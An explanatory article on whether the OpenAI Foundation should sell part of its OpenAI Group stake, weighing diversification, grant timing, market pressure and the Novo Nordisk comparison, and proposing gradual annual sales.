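The simplest reason to sell shares is to diversify. The Foundation has nearly all its assets in one unprofitable company, which few advisers would recommend to any other charity. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits and foundations, told the Chronicle that it would press the Foundation to spread its assets in case the AI boom ends badly.

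If the Foundation sold $25 billion of shares at the autumn 2026 price, enough to cover its whole commitment, it would give up about 9 percent of its shares, and its stake in the company would fall from 22.1 to 20.1 percent. The table shows what that $25 billion could become by October 2040.

| Choice | If OpenAI's share price reaches the warrant's strike | If it falls by 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
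| Keep the shares | $118 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sell, and earn 6% a year elsewhere | $56 billion | $56 billion |

By selling, the Foundation gives up $62 billion in the good case and gains almost $49 billion in the bad one. The $62 billion would hardly matter in the good case, because the Foundation's remaining shares would be worth more than $1.1 trillion. In the bad case, its remaining shares would be worth about $75 billion, so the money it had set aside would make up more than two-fifths of its wealth.

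The warrant strengthens the argument because it pays the Foundation if OpenAI Group does extremely well, no matter how many ordinary shares the Foundation has sold. The Foundation can therefore sell shares to protect itself against a collapse and still benefit if the company succeeds on that scale.

Timing is another reason, though it matters more for some programmes than others. Money for model safety or defences against engineered diseases does the most good before dangerous systems are widely available. If those systems arrive within a few years, a larger grant in 2040 can't replace a smaller one in 2027. By contrast, advanced AI might let the same money pay for much more progress in Alzheimer's research later, though patients who die in the meantime wouldn't benefit.

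The Foundation's small staff limits how fast it can spend, but that isn't a reason to delay selling. It could sell shares now, hold the proceeds in safer investments and make grants as it hires people. Selling would also mean the Foundation loses less money if a safety decision hurts the share price.

### The case for holding

Taylor's argument for holding shares is that the Foundation's resources grow with the company, and so far they have. The share price roughly doubled in the first year, so the Foundation would have missed about $70 billion in gains if it had sold half its shares at closing.

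This is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. A price that has doubled can also fall by half, and the Foundation has no special reason to expect OpenAI to beat the market from here. The Foundation's directors know more about OpenAI than most investors do, but they can't freely trade on that knowledge, and people who run a company tend to be optimistic about it.

Pressure on the share price is a more practical obstacle. To raise $8.35 billion in a year, the Foundation would have to sell more than OpenAI's employees did in August. It would also compete with OpenAI Group for investors' money. If the sale lowered the share price by 1 percent, the Foundation's remaining shares would lose about $2.7 billion in value.

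Investors may also suspect that an owner that appoints the directors is selling because it knows something bad about the company. A charity can reduce that suspicion by announcing a schedule of sales in advance and keeping to it, so that no single sale seems prompted by private news.

A smaller stake would cost the Foundation little influence, because its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of the stake.

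Some observers compare the OpenAI Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has controlled a drug company for decades while funding science on a huge scale. The Chronicle notes that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. Novo Nordisk also makes large profits and pays dividends, so its owner has cash to give away without selling shares. OpenAI Group pays no dividends, and until it does, the OpenAI Foundation can fund large grants from its stake only by selling shares or borrowing.

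Selling gradually after a listing looks like the best compromise. If the Foundation sold 3 percent of its remaining shares each year, it would raise about $8.3 billion in the first year at the autumn 2026 price, almost exactly 5 percent of the assets in the tax filing. After 14 years, it would still own about 65 percent of its current shares.
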